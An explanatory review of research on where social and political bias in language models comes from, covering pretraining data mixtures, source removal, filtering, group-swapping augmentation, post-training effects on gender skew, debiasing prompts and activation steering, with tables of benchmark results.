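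Chatbots that search the web can give slanted answers without being trained on slanted text. Li and colleagues asked four models about 251 disputed territories and supplied articles from the state media of the countries involved. The models' answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose articles they received. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which states publish largely for foreign readers. A Russian outlet, for instance, wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while a Ukrainian outlet wrote that Russia had annexed it. If a chatbot with search switched on answers differently in different languages, the difference is therefore weak evidence about its training.

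The Llama 2 experiment avoids all of these problems, since the researchers knew which documents they had added. However, they added them through continued pretraining, and recently processed text influences a model more, as Good Authority acknowledges. In ordinary pretraining, the 6,400 scripted articles would be scattered among billions of other documents, and training on later ones would partly undo their effect. Llama 2 had also trained mostly on English, so a few thousand Chinese articles may have been a large share of the Chinese political writing it had processed. On the other hand, a commercial model may train on millions of state-coordinated documents instead of thousands.

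The experiment therefore shows that such text can make answers more favourable, but not how much of the gap in a commercial chatbot is due to such text. To measure that, researchers would have to pretrain two models on mixtures that differ only in whether they include the state-coordinated documents. Trhlik and colleagues did something similar for gender with tiny models, but a model that can discuss China's political system costs far more to train.

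Adding any text might change a model's answers, so a more recent experiment compared the effects of two sources. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes continued training of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI generates with its Grok models. Earlier research had placed Grokipedia to the right of Wikipedia. The two sets of articles were matched, and everything else stayed the same. In simulated debates, the original model and the Wikipedia version were more likely to adopt a left-wing user's position than a right-wing user's. The Grokipedia version reversed this pattern, becoming relatively more receptive to right-wing users, especially those on the radical right.

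Feng and colleagues found mostly small shifts and concluded that a model's original leaning is hard to change. The Grokipedia result suggests this is not always true, but it concerns how readily a model comes to agree with a user, which may be easier to change than the opinions the model gives when nobody is arguing with it.

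## Why it is hard to remove bias by changing the training data

If adding documents can give a model a slant, removing or rebalancing documents should be able to reduce one. Developers can drop a source, change the mix of sources, filter out certain documents, add copies of sentences with the groups swapped, or add text written to counter the bias. Some of these methods have clearly worked in small experiments, but many reported changes are no larger than the difference in bias between two models trained on the same text.

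### How much models differ by chance

The random seed of a training run sets the model's initial parameters and the order of its training text. To find out how much the seed affects bias, Yahia and colleagues tested ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. Their overall scores ranged from 48.84% to 52.77% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.55% to 59.50% on StereoSet, with standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.84 percentage points. A researcher who tested only one of these models on CrowS-Pairs might have reported a slight lean towards stereotypes or a slight lean against them, depending on the seed.

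They also tested 25 models from a collection called DataDecide. Each has about a billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens with the same settings. The models differ only in their data recipe, which is the choice of corpora, sources and filters. Average scores ranged from 52.00% to 59.75% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.35% to 63.68% on StereoSet, so no recipe brought either average down to 50%.

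The ten seeds give a rough estimate of how much chance contributes to these differences, rough because the seed models are smaller and were trained on a different corpus, the Pile. The gap between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run, so two models trained on the same text should differ by more than about 3.35 points on CrowS-Pairs, or 2.33 on StereoSet, only once in 20 comparisons. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and chance alone would put about 15 of them over each threshold. In fact, 47 pairs exceed it on CrowS-Pairs and about 40 on StereoSet. Some recipes do seem to matter, but roughly five pairs in six differ by no more than chance could explain.

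For single types of bias, the seed can matter more than the recipe. The table gives standard deviations on CrowS-Pairs, in percentage points.

| Type of bias | Sentence pairs | Across 10 seeds | Across 25 recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 320 | 1.31 | 2.76 |
| Socioeconomic status | 190 | 1.53 | 2.31 |
| Religion | 111 | 1.74 | 2.93 |
| Race | 508 | 2.25 | 2.28 |
| Nationality | 216 | 2.48 | 2.37 |
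| Age | 91 | 3.85 | 5.24 |
| Disability | 65 | 3.91 | 3.08 |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 5.91 | 3.93 |

Scores for physical appearance varied by 19.44 points across the seeds and 15.28 across the recipes. This type has only 72 pairs, so 19.44 points is a difference of 14 pairs. Gender is the bias type where the recipe most clearly matters more than the seed, although the two standard deviations are much closer on StereoSet (1.65 and 1.36).

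Choosing the training seed that scores best on a bias benchmark is not a remedy. The seed closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet, and the seeds' rankings changed during training.

### Dropping a source

The simplest remedy is to leave out a source that seems especially biased. Four of the recipes are versions of the Dolma corpus that leave out Reddit, code, both code and mathematics, or FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers. Removing Reddit moved the gender scores towards 50% on both tests, but the race scores moved in opposite directions. Overall, the CrowS-Pairs score went from 56.17% to 56.29% and the StereoSet score from 60.97% to 60.40%. Both changes are well within the range of chance. Removing FLAN lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score by 0.89 points but raised the CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance.

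Every removal raised the physical appearance score on CrowS-Pairs (72 pairs) and the religion score on StereoSet (79 items). All four comparisons use the same full-Dolma model as their baseline. If that model happened to score low on these items, every other version would look worse even if the removals had no effect.

Removing one source has little effect on an association that also appears in all the others. Suppose women make up 30% of the gendered mentions of doctors in a corpus, and one source supplies 3% of all the gendered mentions, of which 10% are female. Removing that source raises women's share only to (0.30 − 0.03 × 0.10) / 0.97, or about 30.6%. The effect could be larger for prompts written in that source's style, but these tests don't measure that.

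Removing a biased source also removes whatever else it contained. Reddit, for instance, has a lot of dialogue, which seems to help models reason about people.

### Changing the proportions

Reweighting keeps every source but changes how much of each the model trains on. Five of the recipes range from all Dolma to all DCLM-Baseline, the collection that supplied OLMo 2's web text, in steps of 25 percentage points.

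| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 57.66% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 58.56% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 58.62% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 59.15% | 61.92% |

Yahia and colleagues point out that the StereoSet scores neither rise nor fall consistently, and that the 75% mixture scores higher than either corpus alone. A developer who tested only the two pure corpora would not have predicted that. But the peak may be noise, because only one of the ten pairs of scores, 60.97% and 63.49%, differs by more than the chance threshold, and only just.

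The CrowS-Pairs scores rise at every step. The total rise of 2.98 points is below the threshold, but five unrelated scores would rise at every step only once in 120 times. A model may therefore learn more of the stereotypes in that test from DCLM-Baseline.

Developers such as Ai2 normally choose weights to improve performance in areas like mathematics and programming, so choosing them to reduce bias instead is also likely to make the model somewhat less capable.

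### Filtering documents

Several recipes keep only the documents that a quality classifier ranks highest. The first classifier in the table is a replica of the one used for DCLM-Baseline. The second comes from FineWeb-Edu and favours educational text.

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC, a web collection | 56.05% | 61.68% |
| Its top 20% by the DCLM classifier | 58.44% | 62.73% |
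| Its top 10% by the DCLM classifier | 59.75% | 63.68% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.15% | 61.92% |
| Its top 20% by the DCLM classifier | 59.45% | 62.77% |
| Its top 10% by the DCLM classifier | 57.30% | 62.92% |
| Its top 10% by the educational classifier | 55.40% | 60.30% |
| Its top 3% by the educational classifier | 52.00% | 59.97% |

Keeping only the 10% of documents that the DCLM classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.85 on DCLM-Baseline. The fall alone could be chance, but the two effects differ by 5.55 points, and a difference above about 4.7 would occur by chance only once in 20 times. So the effect of a filter probably depends on the corpus. One likely reason is that DCLM's makers had already used the original classifier to select DCLM-Baseline, so a second pass chooses among documents that are already similar in the qualities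 the classifier measures.

The educational classifier had the largest effect. Keeping only the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 7.15 points, more than twice the chance threshold. This looks like a real reduction, at least on this test, although the paper's main text focuses on how inconsistent the recipes are. On StereoSet, the score fell by 1.95 points, which is within the range of chance. The result may not apply to other corpora, since the model trained on FineWeb-Edu itself scored 57.19% on CrowS-Pairs, almost exactly the average for all 25 recipes.

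This filter also discards 97% of the text. FineWeb-Edu contains almost no African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans use, so a developer could improve a model's score on stereotypes about Black Americans by removing nearly all text written in that variety.

Filters that target bias also delete useful knowledge, because they remove whole passages. For example, a filter for the belief that doctors are men could delete a history of women's admission to medical schools, which has to mention that belief. Developers mostly filter for other things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal data, among others, but doesn't mention one for stereotypes.

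### Swapping the groups

Counterfactual data augmentation rewrites sentences to balance a corpus. Given "The surgeon washed his hands", for example, software writes "The surgeon washed her hands". *FairLangProc* (2025) describes a two-sided version, which keeps both sentences, and a one-sided version, which discards the original. If 80% of the surgeons in a corpus are men, the two-sided version makes the split 50/50, while the one-sided version reverses it to 20/80.

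Two-sided swapping reduced bias in the small model that Trhlik and colleagues trained from scratch, but it also slowed the model's learning of some aspects of language. With longer training, the model nearly caught up with the original. Adding random duplicate sentences hurt performance by the same amount, so the harm seems to come from repetition rather than from the swaps. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the corpus, randomly changing references to race and gender. This reduced bias more than swapping did and slightly improved performance.

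Using a word list to swap gender and race words produces errors. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes rules for deciding whether "her" should become "him" or "his", and for leaving phrases such as "Black Friday" and "White House" unchanged. Its method doesn't change names, so a sentence about Maria can end up referring to her as "he". It also swaps the words for everyone mentioned, not just the main person.

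Other swaps produce text that is grammatical but false. If software exchanges "Muslims" and "Christians" in an article about Ramadan, a model trained on the new version learns something untrue. Swapping is also unsuitable for correcting most political slant, because exchanging the names of two governments in a news report makes the report false.

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, tried to avoid such errors. They filtered out explicit stereotypes, then used language models to help write gender, religion and age swaps that fit the grammar and context. This made the dataset less biased, but when they fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on it, these did not consistently improve on bias tests.

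Görge and colleagues partly blame the tests. Timing is probably another reason, because Trhlik and colleagues' models learned from balanced text from the start, whereas the fine-tuned models had already learned the associations from a far larger corpus. Görge and colleagues also warn that many studies ignore the effect of fine-tuning itself. If researchers only compare a model fine-tuned on cleaned text with the original model, they may credit the cleaning with a change that any extra training would have caused.

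### Experiments with toxic text

Research on toxic text, such as insults and threats, has produced clearer results. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that developers may have to choose between a model that writes less toxic text and one that is better at identifying it. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of such choices but did not eliminate them.

In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), training GPT-2 XL on a detoxified corpus greatly reduced the toxic words in its output but also made its replies to toxic prompts somewhat shorter. Trhlik and colleagues found that removing toxic text reduced stereotyping but slightly lowered performance. When they instead had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic and hateful sentences (3.39% of the corpus), bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewrites introduced Llama's own biases.

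A less toxic base model does not always become a less toxic chatbot. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They scored the toxicity of the models' replies from 0 to 100. With 10% 4chan text, the base model's score on one set of prompts rose from 41.40 to 49.50. But after preference training, the model with 4chan text scored only 27.45, compared with 38.86 for the model without it. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was much smaller (37.62 compared with 39.27). Toxicity after preference training began to rise again when 4chan made up 20% of the text.

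Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text forms a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately on average when the model's training data included 4chan. The evidence comes from small models, with two training runs per data mixture.

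Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also found that filtering alone can backfire. They scored web documents for harmfulness, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the text, and gave them the usual post-training. They then trained the models further on mathematics problems, because even harmless extra training can weaken safety behaviour. Finally, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

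| Pretraining text | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Plus less safe documents, rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus warning markers, with decoding that avoids them | 8.4% |

In one of the rewrites, a page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. For the last row, software inserted a special marker throughout the unsafe documents. When the trained model generates text, the system repeatedly discards the half of the candidate texts that the marker is most likely to follow. The models did about as well on standard tests as those trained on raw web text, but Llama 3.1 8B had to generate more than 100 billion tokens of replacement text.

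A follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the added text first appeared. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe documents was the least safe. The safest models began with safe documents and received the added text after 20% or 60% of pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that, for text about AI, adding documents about well-behaved systems helped more than only removing discussion of badly behaved ones.

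### Why stereotypes differ from toxicity

These studies measured insults, harmful compliance and the behaviour of AI systems, so their results may not apply to stereotypes. Toxicity is usually visible in a single passage, which developers can find with a classifier and then delete, rewrite or mark. Some stereotypes are too, such as a claim that a nationality is lazy. But much social bias exists only in the proportions of a corpus. "The doctor picked up his bag" is harmless on its own, and the corpus is skewed only if such sentences greatly outnumber those with "her", which a classifier that judges one document at a time cannot detect.

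Exposure to toxic text can help a chatbot avoid writing insults, perhaps because it learns to recognise them. But additional sentences about male doctors only make "he" more probable, without teaching the model to recognise a stereotype. Text that explains and criticises stereotypes might have an effect like that of Maini and colleagues' rewrites, but their experiments did not test this.

### Tracing an answer to documents

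If researchers could find the documents behind a biased answer, they could edit only those. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that searches a fully open model's training text for exact matches with its answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool splits the answer into tokens and, starting at each word, uses an index to find the longest run of tokens that also appears in the training text. It then discards any run contained in a longer one. In an answer about Celine Dion, it finds phrases about her birthplace and her win at the 1988 Eurovision Song Contest.

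A long match shows that the corpus contains the phrase, and a rare phrase may well be memorised, but a match does not show that the document caused the answer. "He picked up his bag" presumably occurs in a great many documents, and none of them in particular explains why the model made its doctor a man. An answer can also express a stereotype in words that no document contains. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that exact matching works poorly when wording changes. When the researchers renamed the variables in passages of code longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace, an exact-matching tool, scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than another method at ranking the true source.

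Other tools search the training data by meaning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training passages most similar to an answer, but states that this similarity is a proxy for influence and does not show that the passages caused the answer.

Influence functions aim at the causal question more directly. They estimate how an output would change if a document z counted slightly more in training:

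influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, f is the output of interest (such as how much more probable "he" is than "she"), L is the loss on the document, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that the alternative, retraining the model without each document in turn, is usually infeasible.

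Even an exact calculation of one document's influence would be of limited use for a widespread stereotype. If 70,000 of 100,000 gendered mentions of doctors are male, removing one of them lowers the male share from 70% to 69.9997%. The random seed used in training has a far larger effect than that. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, note that standard methods ignore this randomness, and propose estimating how the data changes the whole range of models that training could produce. Another problem, noted in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), is that the examples that most influenced a model in the past may not be the best ones to train it on next.

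In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether suspected training documents contribute to gender bias. They chose test sentences on which a model did better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for a profession. In one stretch of the training text, they found the documents that mentioned those professions, swapped the pronouns, and retrained the model on that stretch from a saved checkpoint. Gender bias fell, which is causal evidence that these documents contributed to it. But they did not account for all of it, so the rest must come from text that this kind of search misses or from earlier training.

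### The cost of experiments

Retraining is the most reliable way to test a change to the corpus, but it is expensive, and results vary by chance between runs, so each recipe has to be trained several times. If CrowS-Pairs scores have a standard deviation of 1.21 points across runs, a researcher would need about 23 runs of each recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point, or about six runs of each for a difference of two points. Yahia and colleagues had one run per recipe.

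The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about 350 times as much computing as training one of the DataDecide models. Few developers would repeat such a run even once to improve a bias score. Nadkarni and colleagues save money by repeating only part of the training, but this method can't show what would have happened if the text had been different from the start.

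The other way to cut costs is to train on much less text. Trhlik and colleagues applied several existing debiasing methods to BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words, and to a similar, already available model trained on far less text. The changes in bias and performance had a correlation of 0.98 between the two models. They recommend using such cheap models to find promising methods, which would then need to be confirmed on larger models. They also warn that models that fill in hidden words cannot replace models that continue a text, the kind chatbots use.

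## What fine-tuning, preference training, prompts and steering change

Developers who can't afford to pretrain a model again can still change how it behaves. Post-training uses a tiny fraction of the text used in pretraining, and adding a few sentences to a prompt costs almost nothing. But studies of how post-training affects bias seem to contradict each other. One found that it turned a strong skew towards men in a model's writing into a skew towards women. Another found that stereotypes learned in pretraining remained almost unchanged.

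### How tuning acts on a skew

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, but on requests paired with good replies. It therefore moves the proportions in the model's output towards those in the replies. If 39% of the doctors in the replies are women, training stops increasing the share of women among the model's doctors once that share reaches 39% in similar conversations.

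Preference training has no such stopping point. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a better reply y₁ and a worse reply y₂ to the same request and minimises

−log σ(β [log π(y₁)/π₀(y₁) − log π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)])

Here π is the probability the model gives to a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave before preference training, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A smaller β lets the model move further from where it started. Suppose that two replies are identical except that one makes the doctor a woman and the other a man, and that a fraction p of the comparisons favour the woman. With enough training, the odds of a woman become

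new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, a common setting, and p at only 52%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.2. The share of women among the doctors a model writes about would then rise from 39% to 59%. Real training usually stops well before reaching this point, and real pairs of replies differ in many other ways. Still, the formula shows how a slight tendency in the comparisons could cause a large change, even if most of the doctors in the preferred replies are men.

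### OLMo's answers after post-training

Thaler and colleagues tested the base OLMo 7B model and two post-trained versions. One had only supervised fine-tuning, on the Tulu 2 collection. The other also had preference training with DPO, on the UltraFeedback set of comparisons. The average association score, which measures distance from equal shares, was 0.35 for the base model, 0.21 after fine-tuning and 0.25 after preference training.

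The score doesn't measure the direction of the skew, so these averages don't show the main change. The preference-trained model and Dolma, its pretraining corpus, both score 0.25, but Dolma skews mostly towards men and the model mostly towards women. The table converts the scores for six sectors into women's share of the gendered words.

| Sector | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
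|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 7% | 22% | 27% |
| Installation and repair | 10% | 23% | 32% |
| Protective service | 12% | 31% | 50% |
| Architecture and engineering | 12% | about 50% | 70% |
| Life and social science | 22% | 72% | 81% |
| Healthcare support | 48% | 75% | 87% |

Healthcare support started almost perfectly balanced, with a score of 0.02. The score rose to 0.25 after fine-tuning and 0.37 after preference training. If the standard is equal shares, post-training created a large bias. But women hold most caregiving jobs in the United States, so the same change could count as an improvement if the standard is labour statistics.

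The preference-trained model over-represents women more clearly than the fine-tuned one, although Thaler and colleagues describe both as doing so. When replies are counted instead of gendered words, women's average share was 10.53 percentage points higher than in Dolma after fine-tuning and 27.12 points higher after preference training. Women's average share in Dolma must be between 25% and 34%, given Dolma's score and that only 28 of its 220 occupations lean female. Women therefore make up roughly 36% to 44% of the fine-tuned model's workers and 52% to 61% of the preference-trained model's.

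The tuning data offer a partial explanation. Gendered words near occupations in Tulu 2 are 61% male and 39% female, which is more balanced than Dolma and close to the fine-tuned model's average. The match is weaker in individual sectors, such as installation and repair, where 52% of the gendered words in Tulu 2 are female but the fine-tuned model's share was 23%. In UltraFeedback, the preferred replies lean towards men by an average of 12.8% and the rejected ones by 20.4%. If preference training responds to the difference between the two sets, as the DPO formula implies, it would push the model towards women even though both sets lean male. Nobody has tested this by retraining OLMo on comparisons balanced by gender.

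The order of the sectors hardly changed. At every stage, construction has the lowest share of women in the table and healthcare support the highest. Gadhia and colleagues found a similar pattern in the newer OLMo 3, where post-training made workers female more often across occupations but left the base model's occupational stereotypes in place. When prompts specified the worker's gender, post-training changed stories about men and women in different ways. This difference largely disappeared when the prompt left the gender open, and a story's style and wording then depended mainly on the occupation.

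### Sentence pairs and internal states

Yahia and colleagues used sentence-pair tests on OLMo 2 at the same stages. The table gives the 1-billion-parameter model's scores on CrowS-Pairs, where 50% means no preference.

| Stage | All pairs | Gender | Race | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 59.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.1% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 56.5% |
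| After preference training | 59.9% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.9% |
| Finished chatbot | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

The overall score moved by less than a percentage point, partly because a fall in the race score offset a rise in the nationality score. Both changes were small, at 19 of 508 pairs for race and 10 of 216 for nationality.

On StereoSet, the researchers measured how strongly three small models preferred the stereotype before and after post-training.

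| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% | −2.6% | +14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% | −4.0% | +9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% | −1.8% | −8.9% |

Only three of these nine changes are clearly different from zero: the two increases for profession and OLMo's increase for gender. So there is no sign that post-training reduced these preferences, and it seems to have strengthened them slightly in a few cases.

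Yahia and colleagues then extended their causal tracing to pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its chatbot version. They added noise to the group word in the chatbot and used the base model's internal state to undo the effect, then did the same in the other direction. At the first layer, the other model's state recovered almost exactly as much of the preference as the model's own state did, with a difference of at most 0.024 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. They conclude that post-training preserves the representations of bias that a model acquires in pretraining.

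That conclusion is probably right, but the swap was likely to succeed anyway, because post-training had barely changed these models' parameters. The median cosine similarity between matching parts of the two versions was between 0.987 and 0.9999, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. An early internal state for any word, biased or not, could presumably be swapped just as easily.

### Why the two results differ

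One explanation, which can't be the whole answer if taken literally, is that post-training changes what a model writes but not the probabilities underneath. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*. But a model's replies are drawn from its probabilities, so if OLMo writes about more women, it must have become more likely to produce women's names and pronouns somewhere.

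The change probably occurs in conversations. A chatbot's input contains markers that show where the user's turn ends and its own begins, and these work like a distinctive writing style. A model can learn to change how often it produces different continuations after these markers while keeping the old frequencies for other text. Sentence-pair tests score plain sentences with no user or request, so they would miss much of this change.

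The tests also measure different things. Thaler and colleagues measured how often a model assigns a given occupation to a woman. Many StereoSet items keep the group fixed and vary the description, such as the choice between "lazy" and "diligent" Italians. A model could make every doctor a woman without changing its answer to any of these items. CrowS-Pairs includes pairs that swap the group, but a general shift towards women would raise the score on some of them and lower it on others, depending on whether the stereotype is about women or men.

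The results for OLMo 7B fit this. Post-training multiplied the odds of a female word by 4 to 17 in all six sectors of the first table, with the smallest increases in manual work. It made female words more likely overall but didn't remove the differences between occupations, which are mostly what sentence-pair tests detect.

A third study, *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), allows a more direct check because it used the same measure for probabilities and written answers. The researchers, most of them at Apple, tested models on WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and use a pronoun for one of them. The grammar shows which one in half of the sentences and leaves it open in the rest. The researchers calculated a selection bias for each occupation. If a model picks the mechanic in 80% of sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she",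 its selection bias for mechanics is 50 points. The overall figure is the average size of this gap across 40 occupations, regardless of which pronoun has the higher rate.

Instruction tuning slightly reduced the selection bias in Falcon 40B's probabilities, from 30.93% to 29.46%. In its written answers, the bias rose from 23.81% to 28.23%, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The rise came entirely from the ambiguous sentences, where the bias went from 33.34% to 45.41%. Where the grammar settled the answer, it fell from 14.76% to 11.04%. One likely reason for the rise is that the base model was less accurate at the task, at 79.43% against 92.82% for the tuned version. A model that often picks an answer more or less at random will look less biased than one that consistently uses whatever clue it has, including a stereotype.

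So whether written answers improve while probabilities stay the same depends on what the user asks for. Descriptions of an imaginary worker changed a great deal in OLMo, but forced choices between two occupations still followed the old associations in Falcon.

The prompts also account for an unknown part of the change in OLMo. The base model continued openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber", while the tuned models answered requests, such as one to describe a person who would be a good fit for the job. Thaler and colleagues used both because the base model could not answer requests coherently. But a request to describe a good candidate might lead any model to describe more women. The tuned models could also have completed the original openings, which would have separated the effect of the prompt from that of the training.

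Model size is another difference. The models in the swapping experiment had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Yahia and colleagues tested none above 13 billion. BBQ could not supply the missing evidence, because the 1B and 7B models still favoured particular answer letters after post-training, and that preference can push the bias score towards zero.

### Exchanging the tuning data

If biases came mainly from the tuning data, two base models tuned on the same data should end up with similar biases. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping two models' tuning data. They tuned OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B separately on Tulu 2 and on Flan, the collection normally used for T5, and repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds.

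They then measured 32 biases. Most were cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, but the set also included stereotyping and in-group bias. One test for anchoring asks the model what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. This gave each tuned model 32 scores, and the researchers checked whether the models' scores grouped by base model or by tuning data.

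The models grouped more by base model than by tuning data. The silhouette score is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.104 when models were grouped by base model, 0.028 when grouped by tuning data and 0.014 when grouped at random. The pattern held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two common datasets.

A score of 0.104 is low, so even models with the same pretraining differed a lot. In a finer analysis with a separate score for each scenario, grouping by tuning data also did significantly better than chance (0.034, compared with 0.066 for grouping by base model), so tuning had some effect. The experiment may have understated that effect because, to save computing, Itzhak and colleagues cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original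 ones unchanged. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which could account for some of what the study attributes to pretraining.

The evidence that stereotypes carry over from the pretrained model to the tuned one is correlational but strong. Sivakumar and colleagues compared models' selection biases for each occupation before and after instruction tuning, and found a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B.

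### Debiasing prompts and self-correction

A user or developer can also ask a trained chatbot to be fair. This request, called a debiasing prompt, doesn't change the model's parameters. It only adds to the text from which the model predicts its reply. The prompt works if replies that follow such requests in the training data are less stereotyped. In self-correction, the model answers and is then told to check its answer for stereotypes and try again.

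Sivakumar and colleagues tried several such methods on Llama 3 8B. The accuracy figures in the table are for sentences where the grammar determines who the pronoun refers to. In "stereotyped" sentences, the right answer fits the stereotype, such as a male mechanic.

| Method | Accuracy, stereotyped | Accuracy, anti-stereotyped | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 91.5% | 27.8% |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 98.5% | 89.8% | 25.8% |
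| Self-correction by explaining stereotypes first | 98.4% | 89.6% | 29.0% |
| Self-correction by answering again | 98.3% | 88.8% | 29.6% |
| Neutral placeholders, then the original terms | 91.4% | 89.3% | 5.7% |
| Statement that all workers defy the stereotype | 80.5% | 95.4% | 18.1% |
| Statement that most workers defy the stereotype | 95.4% | 96.6% | 9.3% |

The plain instruction helped a little, and both kinds of self-correction made the bias slightly worse. Only the more elaborate methods had a large effect. In the placeholder method, the model works through the sentence with neutral words in place of the loaded ones before receiving the original terms. This nearly eliminated the selection bias, but the gap between the two kinds of sentence shrank from 7 points to 2 mainly because the model got more of the stereotyped sentences wrong. It did not improve on the others.

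The last two methods begin the prompt with statements, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. With "most" instead of "all", average accuracy rose from 94.9% to 96.0% and selection bias fell by two thirds, the best combination in the table. Neutral statements of a similar form, for example that all people are alive, had almost no effect, so the improvement did not come just from adding a sentence. The improvement depends on knowing which stereotypes a question might trigger, and these aren't known in advance for a chatbot answering the public.

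These results did not carry over well to other models. The study mainly uses correlation to test whether bias has "transferred" from a model's probabilities to its prompted answers. Without debiasing, the correlation for gender was at least 0.94 in all four models. On a question-answering test of other biases, it was at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.69 for religion, but as low as 0.42 for nationality. The placeholder method lowered the gender correlation to 0.69 in Llama 3 8B, but only to between 0.88 and 0.95 in the other three.

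Correlation measures the pattern of bias, not its size, so it can stay high even when a remedy reduces bias. Sivakumar and colleagues put 100 anti-stereotyped examples in Llama 3 8B's prompt, with more examples for the occupations on which the model was most biased. Selection bias fell from 27.8% to 15.1%, but the correlation stayed at 0.91 because the remaining bias followed the old pattern.

They suggest that better reasoning makes a model more responsive to debiasing prompts, since Falcon scored lowest on a reasoning test and responded least to the prompts. This is a guess based on four models, and Llama 3 70B is an exception, since it scored far higher on reasoning than the 8B version but responded less to the placeholder method.

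### Editing, steering and filtering

Model editing changes a few selected parameters to alter one kind of behaviour. In *BiasEdit*, Xu, Xu and colleagues trained small auxiliary networks to calculate these changes. One part of their loss pushes the model to give the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a sentence equal probability, and another penalises changes to its general use of language. They report large reductions in bias on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs with little harm to other abilities. Because the method trains the model to equalise sentence pairs, good results on sentence-pair tests are expected and are only weak evidence that it reduces bias in stories or hiring decisions.

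Activation steering leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the internal state while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the state at some layer, v is a direction and α sets the strength. To find v, researchers typically record the model's states on two sets of text, such as stereotyped and neutral answers, and subtract one average from the other. A single direction can affect everything the model writes, so a large α may also damage unrelated answers. In a brief exploratory experiment, Sivakumar and colleagues found that a few attention heads, the units that pass information between words, were disproportionately biased, and that steering those heads partly reduced the bias.

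An output filter is a separate program that checks each reply and blocks it or asks for another. It works for slurs and explicit claims about a group, which are visible in a single reply. But it can't detect that 90 of the last 100 doctors a chatbot described were men, just as a classifier that judges one training document at a time can't detect a pattern across documents. To correct this, a system would have to keep count across conversations or generate several replies and choose between them at random in fixed proportions, which would multiply the computation needed for each answer.

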